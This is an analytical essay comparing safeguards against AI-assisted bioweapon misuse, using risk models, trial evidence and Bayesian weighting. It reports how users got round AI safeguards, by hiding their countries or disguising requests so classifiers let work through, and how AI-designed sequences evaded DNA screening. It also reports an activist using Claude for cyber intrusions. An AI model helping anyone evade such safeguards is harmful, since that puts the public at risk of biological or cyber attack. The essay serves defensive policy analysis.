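At least one company already restricts access in this way. Axios reported in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that Anthropic had withheld protein design and other research biology capabilities from general access in its most capable AI model. Developers of specialised biological tools could similarly restrict access to data. Steph Guerra, a RAND researcher, told Axios that she favoured tiers of access that reserve the datasets most open to misuse for legitimate scientists.

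The remaining 40% of expert harm comes from people with genuine posts and from people who lie to pass the check or find a way round it. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users hid their countries while asking its AI model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases are a reason to check identities, but also a warning that some users will try to defeat the check. They give little evidence of how often that would work, because hiding a location is much easier than faking a position at a laboratory. Hiding a country also doesn't prove that someone is planning an attack.

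### Why synthesis screening removes 45% or 50%

*Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) describes how mandatory screening would work. Companies that sell DNA or RNA would have to verify that each customer is a legitimate researcher, record every order and compare orders with a list of known dangerous sequences. Guerra would apply the same rules to sales of synthesis equipment. An AI developer does not run these checks, but it can pay for better ones or press for laws that require them. The chief executives of the leading AI companies endorsed an approach to screening in June 2026.

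Screening removes a slightly larger share of the harm from experts than from novices, even though experts are better at evading it, because more of the harm from experts involves an order that a supplier can stop. Suppose that 60% of the harm AI adds through novices involves an order, because some of those who copy known weapons get their material another way, and that suppliers stop three-quarters of that harm. Screening then removes 45% of the total. Suppose also that trained teams use AI mainly for new designs, which nobody can collect from nature, so all of the harm AI adds through them involves an order or a machine covered by the same rules. If suppliers stop half of that harm, screening removes 50%.

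It is uncertain whether they would catch half. Guerra points out that some attackers can grow biological material themselves, and that researchers have used AI to design molecules that screening missed. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that in one case, open-source protein-design software produced variants that screening tools did not reliably detect, and that researchers later patched the gap. Matching orders against a list will always be weakest against something new. The customer check avoids that problem but, like vetted access, has trouble with insiders.

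The novice column can be compared with estimates from a real survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3% as things stood, and at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening, the figure fell to 0.4%. The two measures together therefore removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added, or about 89%.

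In the running example, query blocking and screening would together remove 78% of the harm from novices if they worked independently (1 − 0.4 × 0.55). The experts were more optimistic, but they were judging a stronger package that made frontier AI models proprietary and screening mandatory in every major economy. Some of the fall they predicted may also come from preventing attacks that would have happened without AI. The question was about non-experts, so their answers can't be used to check the expert-acceleration column.

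### How easily the order could change

Query blocking and vetted access protect only the AI model of the company that uses them, so an attacker may be able to use a different model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a guide from an industry body, cautions that how well a safeguard works may depend on the kind of model and how its developer makes it available. Open models are the hardest case. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) warns that people can download them, modify them and run them with no company watching.

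The table assumes that the shares already allow for this. If they did not, and half of the people stopped by query blocking or vetted access could get equally good help elsewhere, query blocking would prevent 3,000 deaths instead of 6,000 in the novice-uplift model, and vetted access would prevent 1,800 instead of 3,600 in the expert-acceleration model. Screening would then rank first in both risk models, because it applies whichever AI model the attacker used. Query blocking would lose its lead in the novice-uplift model if people could use other AI models to cause just a quarter of the harm it stops, and vetted access would lose its lead in the expert-acceleration model at just a sixth. A developer could learn more about its ranking by testing what rival AI models will answer than by refining its estimate of total deaths.

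The order can also change if the safeguards in the table differ in cost. Query blocking would stay ahead of screening in the novice-uplift model until it cost a third more, and vetted access would stay ahead in the expert-acceleration model until it cost a fifth more. The comparison should also count the burden on honest users, such as vaccine research delayed by a classifier, which does not appear in the developer's budget.

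Dividing by cost also assumes that each extra dollar buys the same protection, which is rarely true. Li and colleagues compared three kinds of cost curve for their Ebola measures. Effectiveness rose quickly with spending and approached 100% in the first, approached 100% much more slowly in the second, and rose quickly but levelled off at 75% in the third. They tried every combination of these curves across the three measures in all 37 epidemic models, at three budget levels. The best measure depended jointly on the epidemic model, the effectiveness of the measures and the budget, and a measure that worked well against the disease could still be the wrong choice if it cost too much.

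Query blocking probably follows the third curve. A first classifier catches the plainly worded requests, and further spending has less and less effect on people who disguise their requests. Screening may follow the second curve, since it achieves little while attackers can switch to a supplier that does not screen. With a small budget, the developer might therefore do better with query blocking, even in a risk model where screening would be the better choice with a large budget.

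The same procedure works for cyber attacks, with damage measured in dollars instead of deaths. Refusals mostly reduce the number of attackers and attempts, limits on the most advanced capabilities reduce what skilled attackers can do, and faster repair of software flaws lowers every attacker's chance of success, much as screening does in biology. The nine cyber risk models that Murray and colleagues built cover separate risks, so an analyst using them should add up the damage each safeguard prevents across all nine before ranking the safeguards.

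### RAND's six kinds of attacker

Guerra was also the lead author of an August 2026 RAND report that compares safeguards across attackers. It sorts attackers into six profiles, as ScholarPeer describes, from an individual or small group with few resources up to a state whose AI and life-science research is close to that of the United States. Its nine measures fall into four classes, which manage access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse, and deter people from trying. Query blocking and vetted access would belong to the first class, and synthesis screening to the second.

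The researchers found that the attackers who are easiest to disrupt are often the hardest to deter. An ideologically driven group may depend on information and materials that others can withhold, but have little fear of punishment. A state programme can produce much of what it needs, so cutting off supplies does little, but a government has more to lose if others trace an attack to it. Disruption affects L and O in the harm equation, while deterrence affects R, the share who try. Guerra's article explains how defences against outbreaks can deter attackers. Early detection and forensic work make investigators more likely to identify the attacker, and a fast medical response makes an attack less worth attempting.

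The two risk models only partly match these profiles. A lone attacker with little training fits novice uplift, and a state programme fits expert acceleration. But a small group of trained biologists with strong beliefs and little money could be hard both to stop with query blocking and to deter. Classifying attackers only by skill won't distinguish such groups from other skilled attackers, which is a problem if the developer thinks they matter.

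The RAND report covers only events at least about ten times as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic. Righetti's threshold was 10,000 deaths, and the Forecasting Research Institute's was 100,000. A higher threshold leaves out most of what a poorly equipped attacker could do, so it probably shifts attention towards states and large groups. Two analysts who agree about every attacker could still rank safeguards differently if one counts only the largest disasters.

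RAND recommends building all nine measures as overlapping layers. This makes sense for a government that faces all six kinds of attacker, but a developer with money for one safeguard still has to choose where to start. Comparing how long the safeguards take to build may help it decide. The hardest of RAND's measures would take more than four years to build, and several would be weaker if the United States acted alone. In an invented comparison, one safeguard prevents 4,500 deaths a year but takes four years to build, while another prevents 1,500 a year and starts at once. Over the first five years, the slower safeguard prevents 4,500 deaths and the faster one prevents 7,500.

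In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) instead produced a single priority list. They collected proposals from many sources, matched them to the steps of creating a biological threat and judged each by its likely feasibility and impact. Their seven priorities include removing dangerous information from AI models, filtering the inputs and outputs of biological design tools, and checking metadata and logs before DNA synthesis. A single list is easier to act on, but an impact rating depends on who the attacker is. In the running example, the impact of query blocking is either 6,000 deaths or 600, and a single rating would hide that difference.

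### What separate rankings can settle

The developer can compare the separate rankings side by side and drop any option that is worse than the same alternative in every risk model. Suppose someone proposes a simple keyword filter that costs the same as the other safeguards and would remove 30% of the harm from novices and 5% of the harm from experts. It would prevent 3,000 deaths or 300, depending on the risk model, which is half as many as query blocking either way. The developer can therefore reject it without deciding which model is right. None of the original three safeguards can be dropped like this, not even screening, which ranks second in every model, because no single safeguard beats it in all of them.

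This applies only when the developer is buying a single safeguard. A weaker safeguard may be worth adding later if it stops people the stronger one misses, though a keyword filter probably would not stop them.

Separate rankings can also show that safeguards fall in the same order across risk models that give very different estimates of the threat. For example, in a COVID-19 study, *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023) asked 16 groups to project what would happen in a US county of about 100,000 people under four plans for reopening workplaces. The groups' 17 models varied greatly in how many infections they projected, but their rankings of the plans were generally consistent, and all of them ranked immediate reopening worst for infections. In the combined results, the median number of infections was 48,100 with immediate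 reopening and 8,527 if workplaces stayed closed for six months.

A county official could therefore have known which plan would best limit infections without knowing how large the outbreak would be. The size still mattered for other decisions, such as how many hospital beds to prepare, and a single model was a poor guide to it because individual models tended to capture less than half of the uncertainty in the combined projection. The models' agreement about health also did not settle which plan to adopt, because ranking the plans by days of closure reversed the order.

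Risk models of AI misuse can agree in the same way. If all the added harm comes through one group, the total amount of harm cannot affect the order of the safeguards, just as the result of the volunteer trial could not in the first invented case. Two analysts whose estimates of the danger from novices differ a hundredfold can therefore still rank the safeguards in the same order.

But the COVID-19 result is probably a favourable case. The four plans differed mostly in how much they kept workplaces closed, so almost any model in which people infect each other at work would rank them in the same order. Safeguards against AI misuse act on different steps and different people, so risk models could more easily rank them differently. Shea and colleagues were surprised by the agreement, although they noted that earlier work on Ebola had found something similar.

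The total also stops cancelling out when one risk model includes several groups. In Righetti's estimates, about 12% of the risk AI adds comes from people with biology doctorates and 88% from everyone else. If the invented percentages in the table applied to those two groups, query blocking would remove 54% of the added harm, screening 46% and vetted access 20%. In the variant where only people with doctorates could use AI to find a more dangerous virus, they account for about 61% of added deaths. Screening would then remove 48%, vetted access 42% and query blocking 30%. The ranking changes even though each safeguard is as effective against each group as before.

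### What they leave open

When different safeguards rank first in different risk models, the separate rankings are not enough to decide which to fund. A funder could choose by averaging each safeguard's results across the models or by comparing the worst outcomes, but either method requires a further judgement that is not in the table.

Ranks alone are not enough, because they omit how far each safeguard falls short of the best option. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* treats each model's ranking as a vote, which avoids assuming that different models' projections are directly comparable. If the developer gave two points for first place and one for second, all three safeguards would tie at two points, even though screening falls only 600 deaths short of the best option in one risk model, while query blocking falls 3,000 short.

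Side-by-side rankings also make it easy for people to pick the scenario they like. A product team that does not want to lose customers to identity checks can accurately cite the novice-uplift column, where vetted access ranks last. A research team tired of having its questions refused can just as accurately cite the expert-acceleration column, where query blocking ranks last. Readers with no stake in the result may assume that the two scenarios are equally likely because their columns are the same size.

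The choice of columns can also mislead. If an analyst splits the novice-uplift model into three versions with slightly different numbers, query blocking will rank first in three of the table's four columns, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about who the attackers are. It helps to settle which risk models to include, and why, before calculating how any safeguard performs.

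## Using evidence to weigh the risk models

The separate rankings put different safeguards first, so the developer has to judge how probable each risk model is. This probability is called the model weight, and new evidence should change it according to how well each risk model predicted that evidence.

### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if one risk model is right, divided by its probability if another is right. The analyst updates by multiplying:

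new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the developer initially thinks the novice-uplift and expert-acceleration models are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. A study then produces a result that had a 30% chance of occurring if the expert-acceleration model is right and a 10% chance if the novice-uplift model is right. The result is three times as likely under expert acceleration, so the odds become 3 to 1 in favour of that model, and the weights move from 50% each to 75% for expert acceleration and 25% for novice uplift.

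A result that both risk models predict equally well has a ratio of 1 and should not change the weights, however alarming it is. A test showing that an AI model knows a great deal of virology has a ratio close to 1, because we would expect that result whether the AI model mainly helped beginners or professionals, and also under the null model.

### The Active Site trial

The best evidence about novices comes from a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people from around Boston, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs) of the time, with the safety classifiers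 switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the volunteers had to work out for themselves how to do five laboratory tasks. Three of these (growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus) together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

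Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecasts were 27% with AI and 12% without it.

In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the success rates for each task look better for AI than the main result does.

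| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI probably helped a little, but the trial was too small to show how much. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% on the core tasks. At the success rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Active Site points out that one or two lucky volunteers could have changed the main result.

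Righetti, whose estimates for lone attackers appear earlier, was one of the trial's senior authors. In his scenario, an AI system would raise the success rate of STEM graduates by 10 percentage points in a controlled trial. The AI models of mid-2025 showed no such effect, but the trial cannot quite rule one out, because the 95% interval for the main result extends to 2.62 times the control group's rate, or about 17%.

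### One update, worked through

The forecast of 27% and the control group's 6.6% can serve as two rival predictions for the people with AI. If each of them had a 27% chance of finishing, the probability that exactly 4 of the 77 would do so is

(ways of choosing 4 people from 77) × 0.27⁴ × 0.73⁷³ ≈ 0.0000008.

If each had a 6.6% chance, the same calculation gives about 0.18. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 230,000 to 1 against the forecast.

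That counts only against the prediction that the AI models of 2025 would get 27% of novices through these tasks in eight weeks, however overwhelming it seems. The novice-uplift model doesn't imply this prediction, since someone could accept the model while thinking that the AI models of 2025 were not yet good enough.

To find out how far the result counts against the risk model itself, the analyst has to ask what the risk model led people to expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who accepted the novice-uplift model in 2025 would have given an even chance to the 27% forecast and to AI having no effect yet. Under that risk model, the result had a probability of

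0.5 × 0.0000008 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09.

Under the expert-acceleration model, in which novices gain little, the observed result had a probability of 0.18, twice its probability under the novice-uplift model. If the two models started with equal weights, the weight on novice uplift therefore falls from a half to a third. The version of novice uplift in which novices would get strong help by 2025 is almost ruled out, and has been replaced by a version in which that help comes later.

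How much weight the risk model loses depends on how much probability its supporters had put on the forecast that failed. If they had put 90% on the 27% forecast instead of 50%, the ratio would have been 10. Supporters who keep answering "not yet" are predicting that trials with newer AI models will find more uplift, so the risk model would lose more weight each time a trial did not.

Even against the forecast, the ratio of 230,000 to 1 overstates what the trial showed about AI, because the forecasters also overestimated how many people would succeed without AI. They expected AI to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%, a factor of 2.25. Applying that factor to the actual control rate of 6.6% gives about 15%. At 15%, the chance of exactly four successes is about 0.005, and the ratio falls to roughly 30 to 1.

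That calculation still treats 6.6% as exact, although it comes from only five people. The ratio is only a little over 3 if the analyst instead fits the underlying rate to both groups, once assuming a 2.25-fold effect and once assuming none. Most of the 230,000 came from misjudging how hard the work was for anyone. The main result is weak evidence about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances, and the pooled estimate of 1.4 is a better guide.

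The forecasters' own reactions were similarly mild. Parry and colleagues asked them, before and after they learned the results, to estimate the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

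### Why the volunteers failed

Whether the trial's results hold for newer AI models depends on why so few people succeeded. If they lacked hands-on skill, better answers from a chatbot might not help much. If the AI gave them bad advice, the next release could fix that.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND went back to the volunteers' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks, and found a good deal of bad advice. For the DNA task, volunteers first had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and a suitable way to join them, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so the problem seemed to be their manual skill in the lab.

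But many of those 56 had requested several pieces, and only some of those were right. According to the notebooks, 27 people in the AI group used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left only 29 with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

If all 60 people who requested materials had had a workable plan and had succeeded at that same rate, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even with better advice on this task, people would still have to complete the virus-production task, which only 18% of the group managed.

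Rodriguez and colleagues found that the AI models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the volunteers, and handle badly written questions much better. The "not yet" version of the novice-uplift model predicts this, so the finding should restore some, but not all, of the weight that the novice-uplift model lost because of the trial. Better answers are only one part of success in the lab, and no one has yet published a repeat of the trial with newer AI models.

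A related dispute concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by practice and find hard to write down. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four SecureBio colleagues, 2026) argues that the term covers two very different things. Beginners can learn hands-on techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. The paper also argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

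The trial partly supports them. More than half of the people without AI learned to keep human cells alive, which many had assumed would require a mentor, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But only about 6% of the volunteers completed the core tasks, which suggests that those tasks require more than basic skills.

Expert judgement matters to the choice between risk models because people also need it to use AI well. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack this judgement, so AI that often makes mistakes favours experts. As AI makes fewer mistakes, this advantage should shrink, and novices may gain more than experts, who would have caught the mistakes anyway.

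### Tests without a laboratory

Novices look far more capable when they can do the whole task on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is the Scale AI and SecureBio study whose volunteers had little trouble with refusals.

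Zhang and colleagues used AI models from the same period as those in the Active Site trial, so progress in AI does not explain the gap between 4.16 and 1.4. The tasks were different, because their eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours, did not require anyone to grow or build anything. The sample was also small. Ten people without STEM backgrounds did the written tests, alternating between working with and without AI, and 47 people who could program did the longer coding tasks, typically one each.

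The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't using the models' full ability. If people learn to use AI better, uplift could grow even without better AI models. The result modestly favours the novice-uplift risk model over one in which novices can do nothing useful with expert advice. It doesn't favour novice uplift much over expert acceleration, because under that risk model novices can learn a lot and still fail in the laboratory.

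Trials with experts show gains too. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report released with that AI model, describes a trial in which 33 PhD-level biologists wrote plans for difficult virology work. Those with AI earned 64% of the available marks on average, and those with only the internet earned 37%. Graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

The two ratios, 4.16 for novices and about 1.7 for experts, don't show that novices gain more, because the tasks, AI models and scoring all differed, and someone who already scores 0.37 out of 1 cannot improve fourfold. Ratios are also the wrong measure for the harm equation, which depends on how many percentage points AI adds to the share of people who are able. For example, a fourfold rise from 0.1% adds 0.3 points, while a 1.7-fold rise from 20% adds 14.

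A trial that gives the same task to both groups avoids some of these problems. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students. AI raised the experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now very old, so this is only a slight reason to favour expert acceleration.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a third group, between novices and people trained in the relevant field. These are experts in a neighbouring field, who may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge, while people already trained in the relevant field mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Trials that recruit only novices and trained virologists will miss this third group, which would include a chemist who can do virology with AI's help.

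### Misuse that Anthropic has caught

Records of misuse add to trials of what volunteers can do by showing who is actually seeking help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September report that described the five cases of biologists hiding their countries, contains the most detailed public record for biology.

All five cases involved working scientists. One used Claude to spend about an hour drafting an entire grant application for research on a family of dangerous viruses. Another spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu, but the classifiers confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that these models gave mostly clerical help. In the two toxin cases, the classifier let most of the work through because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons.

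This evidence supports the expert-acceleration model less strongly than it first appears to. Trained people want AI's help with dangerous biology and go to some trouble to get it, but Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. They would have had to hide their locations even to do harmless research, because Anthropic does not offer its services where they worked. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

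However, scientists with good intentions can still contribute to a weapons programme. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet programme Biopreparat thought their work was basic or defensive. In *Anthropic report* (2026), the physician Céline Gounder instead took the cases as evidence of gaps in DNA screening and in US rules on risky research. Those gaps would be worth closing whichever risk model is right.

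The likelihood ratio is probably close to 1, because biologists would use AI that is good at biology even if all the added harm came through novices. The cases would be stronger evidence if they showed that scientists who meant harm were getting further with AI than they could have without it.

The evidence on cyber misuse includes real attacks on real victims. Anthropic concluded that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". For example, in spring 2026 a single French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties and media. The activist broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform. Anthropic says campaigns on this scale would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

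This counts against a null model for cyber. Whether it supports novice uplift is less clear, because someone who works alone may still be highly skilled. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group in the same report were undergraduates, but one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. AI may have made up for their lack of colleagues rather than a lack of knowledge. The report also describes a Russian espionage operation that used AI to rebuild its tools whenever security software detected them, which is a clear case of expert acceleration.

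A larger sample should help with this. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk based on the user's apparent intent and skill, how much the AI model could contribute, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (r = 0.28).

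If skill matters little, AI may be closing the gap between beginners and professionals, as the novice-uplift model implies. But Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, which are hard to separate from the help the user was getting. The score also measures how risky an account looked, not how much harm it did. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

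The selection of accounts is another problem. The researchers chose these 832 from a larger number of banned accounts because those accounts had enough detail to analyse. If investigators tend to notice accounts that are either very skilled or plainly harmful, the unskilled users in the sample will mostly be those doing something serious, and skill would seem to matter less than it does among attackers in general.

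Selection can make reported cases very misleading. Suppose a company detects half of the novices who misuse its AI model but only 5% of the trained teams, because the teams disguise their requests. If it catches ten novices and five teams, novices make up two-thirds of the cases in its report. But about 20 novices and 100 teams misused the model, so novices were only a sixth of the actual cases. Selection can also work the other way. Anthropic says it published its most notable and novel cases, which probably favours skilled users over beginners with clumsy requests.

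An analyst should estimate how likely the published report would be under each risk model, given what the company looks for and chooses to disclose. Detection rates would help more than additional case studies.

### What the trials leave out

No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists in a laboratory. An Active Site trial co-author, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), explained that the trial tested only one threat directly and that trials of expert teams would be much harder. Experts are hard to recruit, success at new research is hard to define, and dangerous work needs closer oversight. The co-author wanted researchers to begin piloting such trials immediately.

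Some newer work comes close to filling this gap. OpenAI has tested whether an AI model can improve a standard laboratory method for joining DNA, which is the kind of help an expert might want, but it did not compare experts with and without AI. Turner describes other tests from November 2026 in which OpenAI's model develops new methods in computational biology and carries out simulated laboratory work, but these also measure the model alone.

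The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a trial in which novices planned on paper how to reconstruct a virus. To find out what releasing its new AI model, Beam, would add, Reflection compared it with a rival model, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet. The trial was too small to produce statistically significant results, and Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

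A hard laboratory test with the AI models of 2025 gave the novice-uplift model little support, while the expert-acceleration model has never had such a test. An analyst who looks only at published results may therefore lose confidence in novice uplift but not in expert acceleration, simply because nobody has tested the latter. Trials also take so long that their results are out of date by the time they appear. Four new frontier AI models came out while the Active Site trial was running.

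Even a perfect set of trials would cover only part of the harm equation. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, so its trial provides no evidence about O, the share of able people who get past practical obstacles. It also provides no evidence about D, the number of deaths, which the expert-acceleration model depends on heavily.

No trial measures R, the share of people who would attack. Volunteers who are paid by the hour to grow cells reveal nothing about who would want to cause an epidemic, and researchers cannot randomly assign that motive. Uplift trials therefore provide almost no evidence for or against the null model.

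The absence of attacks does little to distinguish the models. On Righetti's central estimates, the annual chance of an epidemic is about 1% with AI and 0.15% without it. The chance of a year with no epidemic is therefore 99% if he is right about AI and 99.85% if AI adds nothing (the null model). The likelihood ratio is less than 1.01, so it would take about 80 years without an epidemic to double the odds in favour of the null model. Evidence about failed plots and attempts to buy materials could change the weights much faster, but governments probably hold most of it.

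### Starting weights

Updating the risk models' weights requires starting weights, which have to come from people's judgement. The developer can ask a panel of specialists to estimate, separately before discussion, the probability that most of the harm AI adds over a fixed period will come through people with little training. The developer has to define who counts as trained, since moving STEM graduates from one group to the other can reverse the answer. The specialists then explain their reasons and revise their estimates.

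No published survey seems to have included this question. The closest is the one by Parry and colleagues, in which a quarter of the forecasters put the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times higher. A median alone would hide nearly all of that disagreement.

Their survey also suggests that a panel should not consist only of biologists. The median virologist expected 30% of the volunteers to succeed without AI and 40% with it, much further from the truth than the superforecasters' 8% and 16%. The survey included only 17 virologists, so the comparison is rough. Giving more weight to people with good records might not change the risk estimate much, because the 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone.

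Conditional questions can help explain why forecasters give a risk model a particular weight. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the risk of an outbreak if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold improvement in novices' laboratory success therefore only slightly more than doubled the estimated risk, which suggests that the forecasters expected other obstacles, or people other than novices, to matter a great deal. They did not expect such a result soon, as their median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7% in a trial repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030. However, they made those forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the bad advice had disappeared.

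In the running example, suppose that a panel in early 2025 gave the novice-uplift model a median weight of 60% and the expert-acceleration model the remaining 40%. The middle half of the panel gave novice uplift between 40% and 75%. The Active Site trial favours expert acceleration by a ratio of 2, as worked out above. The developer judges that the improved advice from 2026 AI models favours novice uplift by a ratio of 1.5, and treats everything else as neutral. Together, the two ratios multiply the odds of novice uplift by 0.75. All these numbers are invented.

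| Panel member | Starting weight on novice uplift | Weight after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 40% | 33% |
| Median | 60% | 53% |
| Upper quartile | 75% | 69% |

The evidence moves each person's estimate by about 7 points, but the quartiles are still 36 points apart, at 33% and 69%. The developer should therefore use this whole range, as well as the median, when it averages the safeguards' benefits.

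Multiplying the ratios assumes that each one adds new information. The reanalysis used the same volunteers as the trial, so its ratio of 1.5 should reflect only what the reanalysis showed about newer AI models. SecureBio researchers also worked on the reanalysis, the computer-based study and the essay on tacit knowledge, so an analyst who counted all three as independent support for novice uplift would probably overstate the evidence.

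Nearly every specialist now knows how the Active Site trial turned out, so a panel that met today would give weights that already reflect it. The developer should use those weights as they are, because multiplying them by the trial's ratio would count the results from its 153 volunteers twice.

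## Averaging across the risk models

Once each risk model has a model weight, the developer can combine the separate rankings into one expected benefit per safeguard. Bayesian model averaging does this with two formulas, which Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012), in *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*, write out for decisions about health spending. One formula updates the weights:

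updated weight = starting weight × probability of the evidence in that risk model ÷ sum of the same product over all the risk models.

The other averages the benefits:

averaged benefit = sum over risk models of (updated weight × deaths prevented in that risk model).

The updating formula gives the same answer as multiplying odds by a likelihood ratio, but it also works for three or more risk models. For the median member of the invented panel, with a starting weight of 60% and a likelihood ratio of 0.75, the updated weight on novice uplift is again

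0.60 × 0.75 ÷ (0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 1) = 0.53.

An averaged benefit is an expected value, and the true benefit may be far from it. At equal weights, query blocking prevents an average of 3,300 deaths a year, but it prevents 6,000 in one risk model and 600 in the other. Strong and colleagues' version of the formula keeps this spread visible by averaging the full range of results from each model. An analyst who has simulated both risk models can do the same by pooling the simulated results, with 53% from the novice-uplift model and 47% from the expert-acceleration model.

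### Break-even weights

Let p be the weight on the novice-uplift model, which leaves 1 − p for the expert-acceleration model. With the invented benefits from the running example, the averages are

query blocking: 6,000p + 600(1 − p) = 600 + 5,400p;

vetted access: 1,500p + 3,600(1 − p) = 3,600 − 2,100p;

synthesis screening: 4,500p + 3,000(1 − p) = 3,000 + 1,500p.

| Weight on novice uplift | Query blocking | Vetted access | Synthesis screening | Highest |
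|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,140 | 3,390 | 3,150 | Vetted access |
| 33% (panel's lower quartile) | 2,400 | 2,900 | 3,500 | Screening |
| 50% | 3,300 | 2,550 | 3,750 | Screening |
| 53% (panel's median) | 3,460 | 2,490 | 3,790 | Screening |
| 69% (panel's upper quartile) | 4,340 | 2,150 | 4,040 | Query blocking |
| 90% | 5,460 | 1,710 | 4,350 | Query blocking |

Vetted access is the preferred safeguard when p is below 1/6 (about 17%), screening when p is between 1/6 and 8/13 (about 62%), and query blocking when p is above 8/13. Query blocking and vetted access break even when p is 40%, but this matters only if screening is unavailable, because at that weight screening prevents 3,600 deaths and the other two prevent 2,760 each.

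Screening leads over this wide range even though it ranks first in neither risk model. If either model is right, some other safeguard would do better. But the developer does not know which model is right, and choosing the top safeguard from the wrong one results in at least 3,000 more deaths a year than the best choice would. Screening results in at most 1,500 more under either model.

Compared with screening, query blocking prevents 1,500 more deaths in the novice-uplift model and 2,400 fewer in the expert-acceleration model. These differences give the break-even weight without writing out the lines. The two safeguards are equal when the odds on novice uplift are 2,400 to 1,500, which is a weight of 2,400 ÷ 3,900 = 8/13. If novices did twice as much harm as the example assumes, query blocking's advantage in the novice-uplift model would double to 3,000, and it would overtake screening at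 a weight of 44%.

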